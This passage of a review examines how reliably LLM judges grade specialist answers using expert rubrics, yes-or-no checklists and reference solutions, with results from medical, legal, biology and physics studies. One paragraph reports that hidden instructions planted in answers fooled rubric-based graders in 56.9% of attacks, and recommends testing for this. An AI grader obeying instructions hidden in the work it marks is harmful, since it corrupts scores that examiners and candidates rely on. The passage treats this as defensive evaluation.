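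Zhao and colleagues ran the most careful recent test, for a Chinese benchmark called Med Evidence Bench. Fourteen clinicians helped to build the benchmark and linked every criterion containing a medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Three chief physicians who hadn't written any criteria then marked responses to 159 cases based on real laboratory reports, which gave 1,296 judgements. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against their majority verdict. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two and a fourth who settled disagreements.

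| Study | Outputs graded | Judge | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Health conversations | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.73 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chinese clinical cases | GPT-5.1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Yan and colleagues | Questions from medical forums | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial advice | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
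| Wang and colleagues | Scientific and business reports | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | About 0.96 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Interpretations of laboratory reports | gpt-oss-120b | 0.93 | 0.90 |

All the figures are macro-F1. Wang and colleagues report their experts' agreement as a kappa of 0.912, which is converted in the table to a macro-F1 of about 0.96. The conversion, (1 + κ) / 2, holds when two raters say "met" equally often.

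In four of the six tests, the judge did about as well as an expert. It fell well short in the other two, LiveMedBench and ProfBench, where the experts agreed with each other more than in any other test except that of Zhao and colleagues. When a judge matches the experts, the reason may therefore sometimes be only that the experts disagreed a lot.

The criteria and the material may matter more than the choice of judge. gpt-oss-120b reached 0.93 on the laboratory reports but only about 0.78 on ProfBench. GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.71 on HealthBench's general criteria to 0.80 on PRBench's more specific ones. This fits the idea that specific criteria make up for a judge's missing knowledge, but the tests also differ in other ways. For example, ProfBench's judge was given only the response and the criterion, while the laboratory test's judge was also given the original case.

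### Results by type of criterion

A better test is to compare different types of criterion within one benchmark, with the same judge and the same experts. Zhao and colleagues did this for six stages of interpreting a laboratory report:

| What the criterion concerns | Judgements | Judge | Average physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a clinical index or score | 120 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 174 | 0.912 | 0.873 |
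| Avoiding critical errors | 297 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Citing the evidence that applies | 318 | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 153 | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The judge disagreed with the majority of physicians on 3 of 120 criteria about calculations and on 23 of 153 about applying the evidence. We would expect this difference if binary criteria worked best where the judge only had to compare a result with a stated one. But individual physicians also had more trouble with the evidence criteria, and disagreed with their reference on about 30 of the 153. They presumably knew the medicine, so much of the judge's difficulty probably came from unclear criteria or responses rather than a lack of knowledge. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, and all the responses came from one model.

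ProfBench sorts its criteria into extraction of information, reasoning and style. Its best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.813 for extraction, 0.774 for reasoning and 0.768 for style. The gap between extraction and reasoning is small, perhaps because the categories reflect the work needed to write the response, not to judge it. For example, one reasoning criterion is that a report on vaccine funding "states that vaccines are one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments", and the judge only has to find that statement.

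Style criteria can require detailed checking. For example, one requires a report to round all share prices to two decimal places, so the judge must check every price. GPT-5 scored 0.648 on style with minimal reasoning and 0.794 with a little more. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, so these figures are less certain than the others.

In physics, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.902 and Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, scored 0.604, but in chemistry they scored 0.682 and 0.694. If missing knowledge were the main problem in chemistry, the stronger model should have done better. Something else must limit agreement there, possibly the wording of the criteria or the missing question.

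Abdoli and colleagues come closest to sorting criteria by the knowledge the judge must supply. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote criteria for 103 questions about culture and language, and the researchers classified these criteria as explicit or implicit. A judge can mark an explicit criterion by checking the response against the text of the criterion, while an implicit one requires a native speaker's judgement. Implicit cultural criteria were the main source of error for all five judges, including GPT-5.4, the most accurate. But only one person marked each response, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be that person's mistakes.

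The instructions told the writers to include in every criterion the information needed to mark it. Some criteria still left that information implicit, probably because some expert knowledge is hard to put into words. For example, a native speaker may be sure that a proverb doesn't suit an occasion but be unable to give a rule that an outsider could apply.

Two other studies found similar results. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared examples of factual and subjective items, and found that judges and people agreed on the factual ones. It also reports that, on healthcare advice, the judges tended to overlook patients' emotional and financial circumstances, even where the advice was medically accurate. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges and experts agreed 78–84% of the time on which research plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of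 the time on which was clearer to carry out.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of supplying the knowledge in the criterion, because the easier criteria also test different things. A direct test would be to write the same requirement once without the knowledge ("gives an appropriate dose") and once with it ("gives a single dose of 500 mg to 1 g"), then have the same judge mark the same responses against each version.

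### Strict and lenient errors

Judges using expert criteria are often too strict. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, judges agreed with 89–98% of the experts' "not met" marks but with only 22–49% of their "met" marks. Experts may give credit for a requirement that the response only implies or partly fulfils, while the judge looks for an explicit statement. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians also disagreed more about plausible responses that left details such as medication limits or follow-up plans implicit.

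In the Arabic test, by contrast, four of the five judges were too lenient. The kind of criterion may explain the difference. Most of the marks in that test depended on criteria describing errors, and the response lost points when the judge found one. A judge that overlooks something in the response will be too strict if the criterion describes a requirement and too lenient if it describes an error. Developers should therefore check the two kinds of criterion separately, since the judge's mistakes can cancel out in the total score.

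### Good answers that miss the criteria

Agreement on whether a response meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion belongs in the rubric. To set a threshold for ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 cases and had other physicians mark them. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models' average scores, later judged by GPT-5.1, ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%. These higher scores don't prove that the models give better medical advice. A busy doctor may leave out many of the 30 points because they matter little or seem obvious, while models tend to write at length.

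Length alone can raise a score. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed interpretations of the same cases, scores rose by about 0.058 out of 1 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of the longer responses may have been better, but a longer response is also more likely to mention something on the list of criteria.

Some criteria also require things the question didn't ask for. Med Evidence Bench gives points for stating the rule behind a conclusion and naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts only asked for an interpretation of the case. On average, the models earned 16.5% of those points and 36.6% of the points for applying the evidence. A response could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing anything. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because citations let a clinician check the advice, but acknowledge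 that responses relying on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit.

Independent experts can catch some of these problems by reviewing the criteria before anyone uses them. In PRBench, reviewers accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But a reviewer who considers each criterion reasonable may not notice that an answer could be good without meeting many of them, so grading some expert-written answers against the criteria is also worthwhile, as Zheng and colleagues did.

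### Legal answers with several defensible solutions

The problem of valid alternatives is especially clear in law. Under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. Nagl gives an example of how a list of criteria can violate this rule.

Suppose question A is worth four points and question B six, and B only arises if the answer to A is yes. A student who gives a defensible no to A can earn at most four out of ten. Leaving B out of the total would let that student earn full marks for less work. Neither result is clearly fair, and a judge can't fix this by marking the criteria more accurately. The examiner has to decide in advance how to score the two routes relative to each other. If the student was wrong to answer no, the examiner must also avoid penalising the same mistake again at every later step.

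Criteria can work about as well in legal research as in medicine. In one study in the survey, three LLM judges marked responses against binary criteria written by lawyers. They agreed with the majority of three lawyers at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while pairs of lawyers agreed with each other at 0.64. Nagl warns that this doesn't make the judges better than the lawyers, since a majority verdict is steadier than one lawyer's and so easier to match.

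Supplying the expertise can also help when the grade is a number of points. GPT-5's agreement with human graders on German criminal law scripts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 when the model was given both the sample solution and the grading scheme. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

A list of criteria can also miss a fundamental error. In a Polish study, an LLM judge received the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three because of errors it considered decisive. An expert can define such errors beforehand and attach a large penalty to them, much as Zhao and colleagues do for safety, but nobody has tested whether this would have caught the errors in the Polish rulings.

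Nagl proposes seven safeguards for judges that use such rubrics. An examiner should write or approve narrow criteria that reward arguments as well as conclusions, and provide separate routes for alternative solutions. The judge should quote the passage that earns each mark, and a program should check that the quotation appears in the answer. This check catches invented quotations but not misread ones, such as a rule that the student states only to reject it.

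Before using the judge, developers should test it on answers with known outcomes, including blank answers, padded ones and answers containing hidden instructions to the judge. In one study, 56.9% of attacks using such instructions succeeded against graders using rubrics. Developers should also run the judge repeatedly to see how much its marks vary, and compare its marks with those of people who graded independently. An examiner should make the final decision, with unusual or borderline answers flagged. The system should record how it reached every mark while protecting candidates' data.

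Research supports most of these measures individually, but nobody has tested them together. Nobody has tested whether an automated legal grader gives credit for a defensible alternative or avoids penalising one mistake twice, either. Nagl concludes that the evidence is good enough to use LLM judges for practice feedback and for comparing AI models, but that in graded exams they should only assist an examiner who reads every script.

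## Splitting one grade into many yes-or-no questions

When an expert lists the criteria for a medical or legal answer, the judge no longer has to give one overall grade. Developers have tried to get the same benefit for broad qualities such as fluency by splitting each quality into many narrow yes-or-no questions and adding up the judge's answers. This should help if the narrow questions are easier than the broad one and the judge's mistakes on them cancel out, but neither is certain when the subject is outside the judge's competence.

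### From a broad quality to a checklist

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) built checklists for grading news summaries and chatbot replies. To grade fluency, for example, people first divide it into parts such as grammar, formatting and readability, then write a few yes-or-no questions for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then adds more detailed questions, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, and related ones, such as whether every sentence is complete. Finally, a model removes questions that overlap, that are about a different quality, or for which "yes" wouldn't indicate better writing.

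The judge answers the remaining questions, about 25 for each quality of a summary, and the score is the share of yes answers. A summary that gets 15 yeses out of 20 scores 0.75. Every question has the same weight, so a misspelt name lowers the score as much as a sentence that makes no sense.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduced BinEval, in which a model does all of the splitting. According to a summary of the paper, NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, the model first turns the task description into a list of explicit requirements, then turns each requirement into yes-or-no questions. The score is again the share of yes answers.

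Developers also have to decide whether the judge should see the questions together or one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a free toolkit for grading with rubrics, call the judge separately for each criterion so that its opinion on one doesn't influence the next. This may matter less than it seems, since Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in a pilot test and put related questions in one prompt to save money. *BADGER* (2026), which describes a system for grading business data assistants, reports that in a test of only 50 cases, scoring several qualities in one call changed the scores by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cut the time by about 65%.

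### Results on summaries and conversations

Lee and colleagues tested their checklists with 12 judges, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. They used two sets of texts that people had already rated, SummEval for news summaries and Topical-Chat for chatbot replies. They mainly compared the checklists with G-Eval, a common method in which the judge rates each quality once on a scale.

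The paper's main result is that checklists raised agreement between judges by 0.45. This appears to be an average gain in Krippendorff's alpha over several groupings of the judges. For all 12 judges together, the gain was 0.39 on both datasets, and it was smaller when measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

| Texts | Measure | One rating per quality | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
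| News summaries | Alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| News summaries | Kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot replies | Alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot replies | Kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Alpha and kappa are normally close when both treat ratings as plain labels, but here they sometimes differed widely. For the three largest open-weight judges rating chatbot replies, alpha was 0.01 and kappa was 0.51. The gain of 0.45 may therefore reflect the choice of measure as much as the checklists. Measured by kappa, agreement rose by 0.29 on summaries and 0.11 on chatbot replies.

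The figures for the two methods also don't seem directly comparable, since the checklist figures measure agreement on individual yes-or-no answers and the others measure agreement on ratings. Judges have fewer ways to disagree when they can give only two answers, though Lee and colleagues report that the answer format doesn't explain the whole gain.

Validity improved less than agreement did. Averaged over the 12 judges, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 on chatbot replies. On summaries, the judges with the lowest initial correlations gained most. GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Checklists can also reduce validity, as they did for Mistral Small, whose correlation on chatbot replies fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

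In a smaller test, three people applied the checklists to 20 summaries. Their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with those of three large judges, and at 0.69 with the original ratings, which other people gave without a checklist. Some of the difference between the two sets of human scores is ordinary disagreement between people, but the checklists may also leave out things that the original raters cared about.

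BinEval did slightly better on the same summaries. With Claude as the judge, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.563. It had the best results for coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval did better on relevance. The G-Eval figures came from GPT-4, so some of BinEval's lead may be due to a better model.

The correlation for relevance also didn't improve when the researchers used disagreements with human ratings to rewrite BinEval's prompts, though the correlation for fluency rose by 0.119. A relevant summary picks out what matters most in an article, which requires weighing its points against each other. A list of separate checks doesn't capture this well.

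Asking a single yes-or-no question per quality can do much worse than using a checklist. UniEval, a 2022 method that does this, had a correlation near zero for fluency when the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss, while BinEval's checklist did better with the same judge. This suggests that any benefit of a checklist comes more from asking several narrow questions than from the yes-or-no format.

None of these tasks requires specialist knowledge. The judge can check whether a summary is consistent with a news article by reading the article, and it needs only ordinary English to assess fluency. The results therefore show that splitting can help a judge that is competent in the subject but grades inconsistently, but they don't show that it helps a judge that lacks the knowledge.

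### Specialist biology answers

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, included specialist material. One of its tests, BioTAQ, has 48 questions about laboratory biology, which a small language model answered. Biologists with doctorates wrote between 1 and 22 required items for each question, and three such experts graded the answers.

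The judge either saw the biologists' whole rubric and gave one score, or checked each item in a separate call and answered yes or no, with a program adding up the results. The expertise came from the biologists both times, so this comparison isolates the effect of splitting better than most comparisons do. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale, with 95% intervals.

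| Judge | One rubric | Separate yes-or-no items | Interval, one rubric | Interval, separate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.207–0.323 | 0.109–0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.125–0.238 | 0.100–0.209 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.102–0.205 | 0.096–0.175 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.086–0.191 | 0.099–0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.086–0.163 | 0.096–0.201 |

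Splitting the rubric into separate yes-or-no items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error by about two-fifths. Three research assistants with little training in biology had an average error of 0.187; Haiku did worse than that with a single rubric and better with separate items. The other models' differences are small compared with their intervals. The three smaller models did better with separate items and the two larger ones with a single rubric, so Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once. This explanation fits the CheckEval results, where weak judges gained most, but five models and 48 questions are too few to establish it.

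All five judges had larger errors with separate items on a second biology test, in which AI agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software and experts scored their progress from 0 to 6. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.038 to 0.086. Success on this test depends on a sequence of steps, and a judge that checks one step at a time may miss how they fit together, though the study didn't test this explanation.

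Dev and colleagues also tried splitting more subjective rubrics. They had a model, o4-mini, break a rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and set the weights using artificial examples. They tested this on school essays and on HarmBench, which measures whether chatbots carry out harmful requests. Splitting produced a higher error than a single rubric in all ten combinations of judge and test. For GPT-4.1, the error rose only from 0.134 to 0.136 on essays, but from 0.098 to 0.235 on HarmBench.

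HarmBench was probably a poor candidate for splitting. Its human graders marked whether the chatbot carried out the request, which is already close to a yes-or-no question. Splitting that into nine subcriteria can give a refusal partial credit for harmfulness. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. They used yes-or-no scoring only for the lists of items, so these results are better evidence about splitting than about binary judgements.

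The judges were fairly old and included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models may need checklists less, because they can go through a rubric item by item on their own. But *SCAN* (2025), a study of ways to assess language models, found that splitting a grade into separate measures raised the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, from 0.569 to 0.613. Adding comparisons with other models' responses and baseline answers raised it further, to 0.696, so comparisons may matter more than splitting.

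### Why errors may not average out

A judge's mistakes on individual questions partly cancel out in the total, but only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a judge answers k questions about an output and gets each one wrong with probability e. Count a mistaken yes as an error of +1, a mistaken no as −1 and a right answer as 0. For a given output, each error has a variance of e(1 − e). The error in the final score is the average of the k errors, so its variance depends on the variance of each error and on how every pair of errors varies together. If the average correlation between two errors is r, then

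error variance = e(1 − e)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r).

With ten questions and an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the score is 0.095 if the errors are independent and about 0.18 if their correlation is 0.3. Adding more questions helps much less in the second case:

| Number of questions | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
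| 10 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.16, however long the checklist is. Ten questions with that correlation reduce the variance only as much as 2.7 independent ones would.

Missing knowledge can cause correlated errors. Suppose a checklist for the telephone lease has separate questions on whether the answer uses an acceptable accounting treatment, records the right expense and records the right liability. A judge that mistakenly equates lease expense with cash paid may get all three wrong. Asking the questions in separate calls won't help, because the judge lacks the same knowledge in every call. Separate calls can only prevent errors that spread from one question to the next, such as when a favourable judgement of the writing makes the judge more lenient on the other questions.

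The formula also covers only random variation. Errors that lean in one direction don't average out at all. If a judge passes a share a of the criteria that an output doesn't meet and fails a share b of those that it does, an output that truly meets a share p of its criteria will on average receive

expected score = a + (1 − a − b)p.

A judge that wrongly passes 20% of unmet criteria and makes no other mistakes will give 0.60 to an output that deserves 0.50, whether the checklist has 10 questions or 1,000. Equal error rates can distort scores too. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of met criteria and wrongly passes 10% of unmet ones, an output that meets 90% of its criteria gets 0.82 on average, because it has more criteria that can be wrongly failed than wrongly passed.

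If the error rates are the same for every output, these distortions don't change the ranking, because the expected score still rises with p. This may be one reason checklists looked better in CheckEval than in the RAND study. A general shift or compression of the scores doesn't affect the correlation that Lee and colleagues measured, but it does affect the distance from the experts' scores, which Dev and colleagues measured.

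Rao and Callison-Burch found a large difference between two judges even after averaging over many criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked reports by AI research tools on 65 questions about AI, using 931 yes-or-no criteria written by experienced researchers. The judges agreed on 78.5% of their marks, a kappa of 0.53, but Sonnet gave OpenAI's tool an average of 0.62 and Gemini gave it 0.77. Gemini gave all three tools higher average scores than Sonnet did, though both judges ranked them in the same order. At least one of the judges must have been systematically wrong about how many criteria the reports met, and adding more criteria of the same kind would not show which.

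Running the same judge several times doesn't solve this problem either. On a set of chatbot conversations, taking the majority verdict of three or five runs raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. The researchers tested each setup only once, so these small changes may be due to chance, but they don't suggest a large benefit.

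Error rates on specialist material can also be well above 10%. In another test with *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash marked students' answers to university chemistry questions, using six to eight yes-or-no criteria per question. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 marks. With seven criteria and an error rate of 22%, the standard deviation of a student's score would be about 0.16 even if the errors were independent.

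Some of those errors probably came from not knowing how the graders applied the criteria, rather than from weak chemistry. Splitting the grade left the judge to guess how complete an explanation had to be to earn each mark. Five marked examples helped, raising its accuracy to 80.7%. In an earlier study, RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, had reached 86.8% after training on the graders' marks, though it is very unlikely to have known more chemistry than Gemini.

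### Who writes the questions

A checklist can also fail because it contains the wrong questions, even if the judge answers them well. Lee and colleagues tried having models choose the parts of each quality, but the models often confused one quality with another, such as coherence with fluency, so people chose the parts and wrote the first questions. Removing the questions GPT-4o later added lowered the average correlation with human ratings by only 0.02, so most of that correlation came from the human-written questions.

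A model may be able to apply a standard without being able to write it out in full. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks with known answers. In one task, the prompt gave a model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fit the rule. Four Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 when judging and 0.26 to 0.48 when listing. The prompt included the rule both times, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

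In a second task, which was closer to writing a rubric, the models read a description of what a program should do and wrote tests for it. The same models had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 when asked whether a given program was correct, but their tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, mostly because the tests specified the wrong output or checked for something the description didn't mention. A model-written rubric could reject good answers for the same reasons, though Chen and colleagues didn't test rubrics for written work.

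Omissions are especially hard to catch. When the researchers planted errors in lists, models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an item on the list, but has to know the subject to notice a missing one. A second model reviewing a checklist will therefore probably remove some bad questions without supplying the missing ones.

The same limit may apply to automatic methods for improving a rubric. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) describes one that splits coarse criteria, removes overlapping ones and flags those that seem to favour a weaker model's answers. Earlier work found that this method improved judges' accuracy, but it starts from existing criteria, so it may miss a requirement that none of them touches on.

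Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering reduced the difference between its judging and listing scores from 0.259 to 0.008 on a task with an explicit rule. When the task was writing program tests, reasoning reduced the difference for a Claude Opus model from 0.274 to 0.096 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Deciding what a good legal or medical answer must contain is more like writing program tests, because no short rule defines the complete list.

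One safeguard is to test the checklist on an answer known to be good. Chen and colleagues discarded every set of program tests that rejected a known correct program. This reduced the share of other correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less for most models, but only 5–39% of the test sets survived. They could keep many more by running the correct program and replacing each wrong expected output with the program's actual output. For written work, an expert could mark a good answer against the checklist and correct any questions that unfairly fail it. This still requires an expert, but it takes much less of their time than writing the checklist.

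Criteria that a model writes from the question alone can't be relied on to supply knowledge the model lacks. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, builds its rubrics this way. The rubrics can specify what kind of evidence an answer needs, but a separate check establishes whether its figures are right. This check breaks each response into individual claims, compares them with the evidence the agent collected, and looks for more evidence if that isn't enough. Claims found to be false become additional criteria, and a critical error limits the total score.

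A model can also extract the criteria from an expert's answer, as in *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), which does this for legal questions. Its method, DeCE, calculates two scores. Recall measures how many of the required points the response covers, and precision measures whether its content is accurate and relevant. Reporting them separately shows whether a response lost marks for omissions or for errors. General-purpose models tended to do better on recall and specialised ones on precision.

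DeCE's scores correlated with experts' judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single score. The experts were four lawyers or legal academics with at least ten years' experience, according to *Thomson* (2026), a later report by DeCE's developers. DeCE's correlation is the best result for splitting on specialist material, and far better than anything in the RAND study. But DeCE's criteria also contain an expert's knowledge of the particular question, so splitting may not account for all of the improvement. In the RAND study, the judge had the experts' items whether or not they were split up, and splitting them did not help strong judges.

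Experts had to revise only 11.95% of DeCE's criteria, which mainly shows that the criteria on the list were sound. If human reviewers are also worse at noticing omissions, the figure may understate how much the criteria left out. Reviewers can find omissions more easily by comparing the list with the expert's answer point by point.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) similarly has a model divide a reference answer into scoring points and weights each by its importance. Reference answers with more information are divided more finely, so they don't all get the same number of questions. Criteria written for the specific question also seem to work better than general ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, cites a code-grading study in which question-specific rubrics far outperformed generic ones.

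These methods still depend on the answer they start from. If an accountant's model answer to the lease question uses the simplified treatment, a response that correctly applies the ordinary one will probably fail several of the extracted criteria, just as it would fail to match a single reference answer. Splitting the answer into ten questions does not correct the low score and makes it look better justified.

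## Open-ended quality grading in specialist fields

Yes-or-no criteria can't capture every part of an expert's judgement. An essay may cover every required point and still argue badly, and no short checklist can determine which of two research proposals is more promising. These cases require judging the work as a whole. To do that, an LLM needs both the expert's knowledge and the expert's sense of what matters.

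### What a quality grade requires

Suppose a physics student writes 300 words on how Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn disagreed about scientific progress, and a marker grades the essay out of 100. The marker first decides what matters, such as accuracy, the strength of the argument and the clarity of the writing. The marker then weighs these against each other. An original argument with a factual slip may deserve more or less than an accurate summary with no argument. Finally, the marker turns the result into a number, and the right number depends on what a 62 or a 68 means in that department.

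An LLM judge can go wrong at each step of grading. It may not know that an essay misstates Popper's view, or it may notice the mistake and give it too little weight. It may also assess the essays well but mark every one ten points too low. A developer can correct the last error by adding ten points to every mark, but this kind of adjustment can't supply missing knowledge or a better sense of what matters.

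An LLM judge asked "Is this a good essay?" must do most of the work of assigning a mark. It has to decide which qualities matter and how much weight to give each, and then set a threshold for "good".

### Physics answers with a definite solution

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared LLM grading across several kinds of physics student work. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, plus a "committee" mark that averaged their marks. The table gives the committee's average distance from the human mark, as a share of the marks available, and its rank correlation with the human marks. Only three of the models could view plots, so the correlations for plots are for individual models.

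| Work marked | Help given to the judge | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | None | 0.216 | 0.70 |
| School and textbook answers | None | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| School and textbook answers | Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.89 |
| School and textbook answers | False solution | 0.316 | 0.77 |
| Essays | None | 0.134 | 0.09 |
| Essays | Marking guidance | 0.129 | −0.04 |
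| Essays | Guidance and marked examples | 0.032 | 0.03 |
| Plots | Description of a 0–5 scale | 0.16 | 0.84–0.91 |

The 771 exam answers covered topics from introductory physics to theoretical astrophysics. Durham University doesn't release the solutions to these exams, so the judges saw only the question, the answer and the marks available. Each judge's marks had a rank correlation of between 0.61 and 0.69 with those given by the people who had set the questions. Errors tended to be larger on questions worth more marks, which usually require several connected steps.

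The 1,151 school and textbook questions had published solutions. Most were worth one or two marks, so marking them was close to deciding whether the answer was correct, even though the judge returned a number. Giving the committee a correct solution cut its error by about a third. The three human markers had an average error of 0.051 against their own majority verdict, which slightly understates their error because each marker's vote counted towards that verdict.

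Giving the judges a false solution more than doubled the error, much as wrong references misled judges of financial answers. The researchers made the false solutions by changing the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten. The judges were partly following instructions, because the prompt told them to compare each answer strictly with the solution.

False solutions distorted the ranking less than they distorted the marks, probably because the judges didn't reject every correct answer. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the judges' average error with a false solution was roughly 0.29 to 0.60, so they still gave those answers about 40–71% of the marks on average. Wrong answers presumably earned little with either solution, so correct answers still tended to rank above them.

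Without the correct solutions, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With the solutions, only two such cases remained. One of the 13 answers gave the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as 4,198,320 newtons, which included only the weight of the water. The official solution of 28 million newtons also included atmospheric pressure.

But the number of fully correct answers that all five judges scored zero rose from 9 to 12. The judges were too strict about rounding and wording. In one case, they rejected an answer of 9.361 yards because the textbook had rounded it to 9.4. Giving the judge a solution helps it notice wrong numbers, but can also make it more likely to reject a correct answer in another form.

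GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the exam, school and textbook answers, so Yeadon and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what to expect with real students. They didn't test whether the judges could solve the problems themselves, so we can't tell how much of the error came from questions outside the judges' competence.

### Essays on which the markers disagreed

Each script contained five essays on subjects such as the Kuhn–Popper debate and interpretations of quantum mechanics. People wrote some of the essays and language models wrote the rest. Five experienced markers graded the scripts out of 100, in steps of five. The researchers set aside five scripts to use as examples and tested the judges on the other 55.

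Without help, the judges gave an average mark of 52.4, compared with 66.3 from the human markers. The human markers' written guidance, which listed course content and possible ideas, raised the judges' average only to 53.6. Adding the marked examples raised it to 64.0 and cut the committee's error from about 13 marks to 3.2. That error is smaller than the average difference of 6.8 marks between two human markers, but this doesn't establish that the committee marked the essays better than a person could.

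The model had learned the usual mark without learning to tell good essays from bad ones. Its rank correlation with the human marks was close to zero with or without the examples. Yeadon and colleagues show how this can happen with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives these marks in reverse order gets the average and spread right but has a rank correlation of −1.

A judge could have done at least as well as the committee without reading the essays. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1. The five markers' marks for each essay were almost unrelated, so averaging them would reduce the standard deviation to about 3. A judge that gave every essay the overall human average would then have an error of about 2.4 marks, compared with the committee's 3.2.

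The human markers barely agreed on which essays were better either. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, and the markers' intraclass correlation was 0.035.

This limits how well any judge could appear to do. When the average correlation between two markers is r, the reliability of the average of five markers is

5r / (1 + 4r).

With r = 0.054, this gives 0.22. Even a judge that ranked the essays perfectly by true quality would be expected to correlate with the average human mark at only √0.22, or about 0.47. The committee's correlation was lower, but this limit is very uncertain because 55 scripts are too few to show that the markers' correlation was above zero.

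The essay results therefore can't show that the judges lacked expertise, because we would see similar results if the human markers were inconsistent or the essays were all about equally good. The judges did consistently give lower marks to essays by language models than to essays by people, while the human markers gave both groups almost the same average. This is the reverse of the self-preference found in other studies, and it suggests that the judges noticed a real difference that the human markers didn't consider important.

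Disagreement among the judges was also a poor guide to their errors on essays. On the school and textbook questions, the spread of the five judges' marks correlated at 0.85 with the committee's error, because when judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. The correlation was 0.40 for exam answers and −0.28 for essays. A developer who sent only the most disputed essays for human review would have caught fewer errors than one who chose essays at random.

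Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges graded essays with high reliability when the rubric was detailed enough. They also cite a study of a thermodynamics exam in which detailed rubrics made the grading less accurate.

### A general grade that worked

The grading of plots is evidence against a simple rule that open-ended grading is unreliable. The researchers used 1,400 plots from 100 submissions to a laboratory course, on tasks such as numerical integration. There was no mark scheme for individual plots. LLM judges and human markers used the same general scale, from 0 for a blank, irrelevant or unreadable plot to 5 for a scientifically correct and clear one with sensible axes, units and labels.

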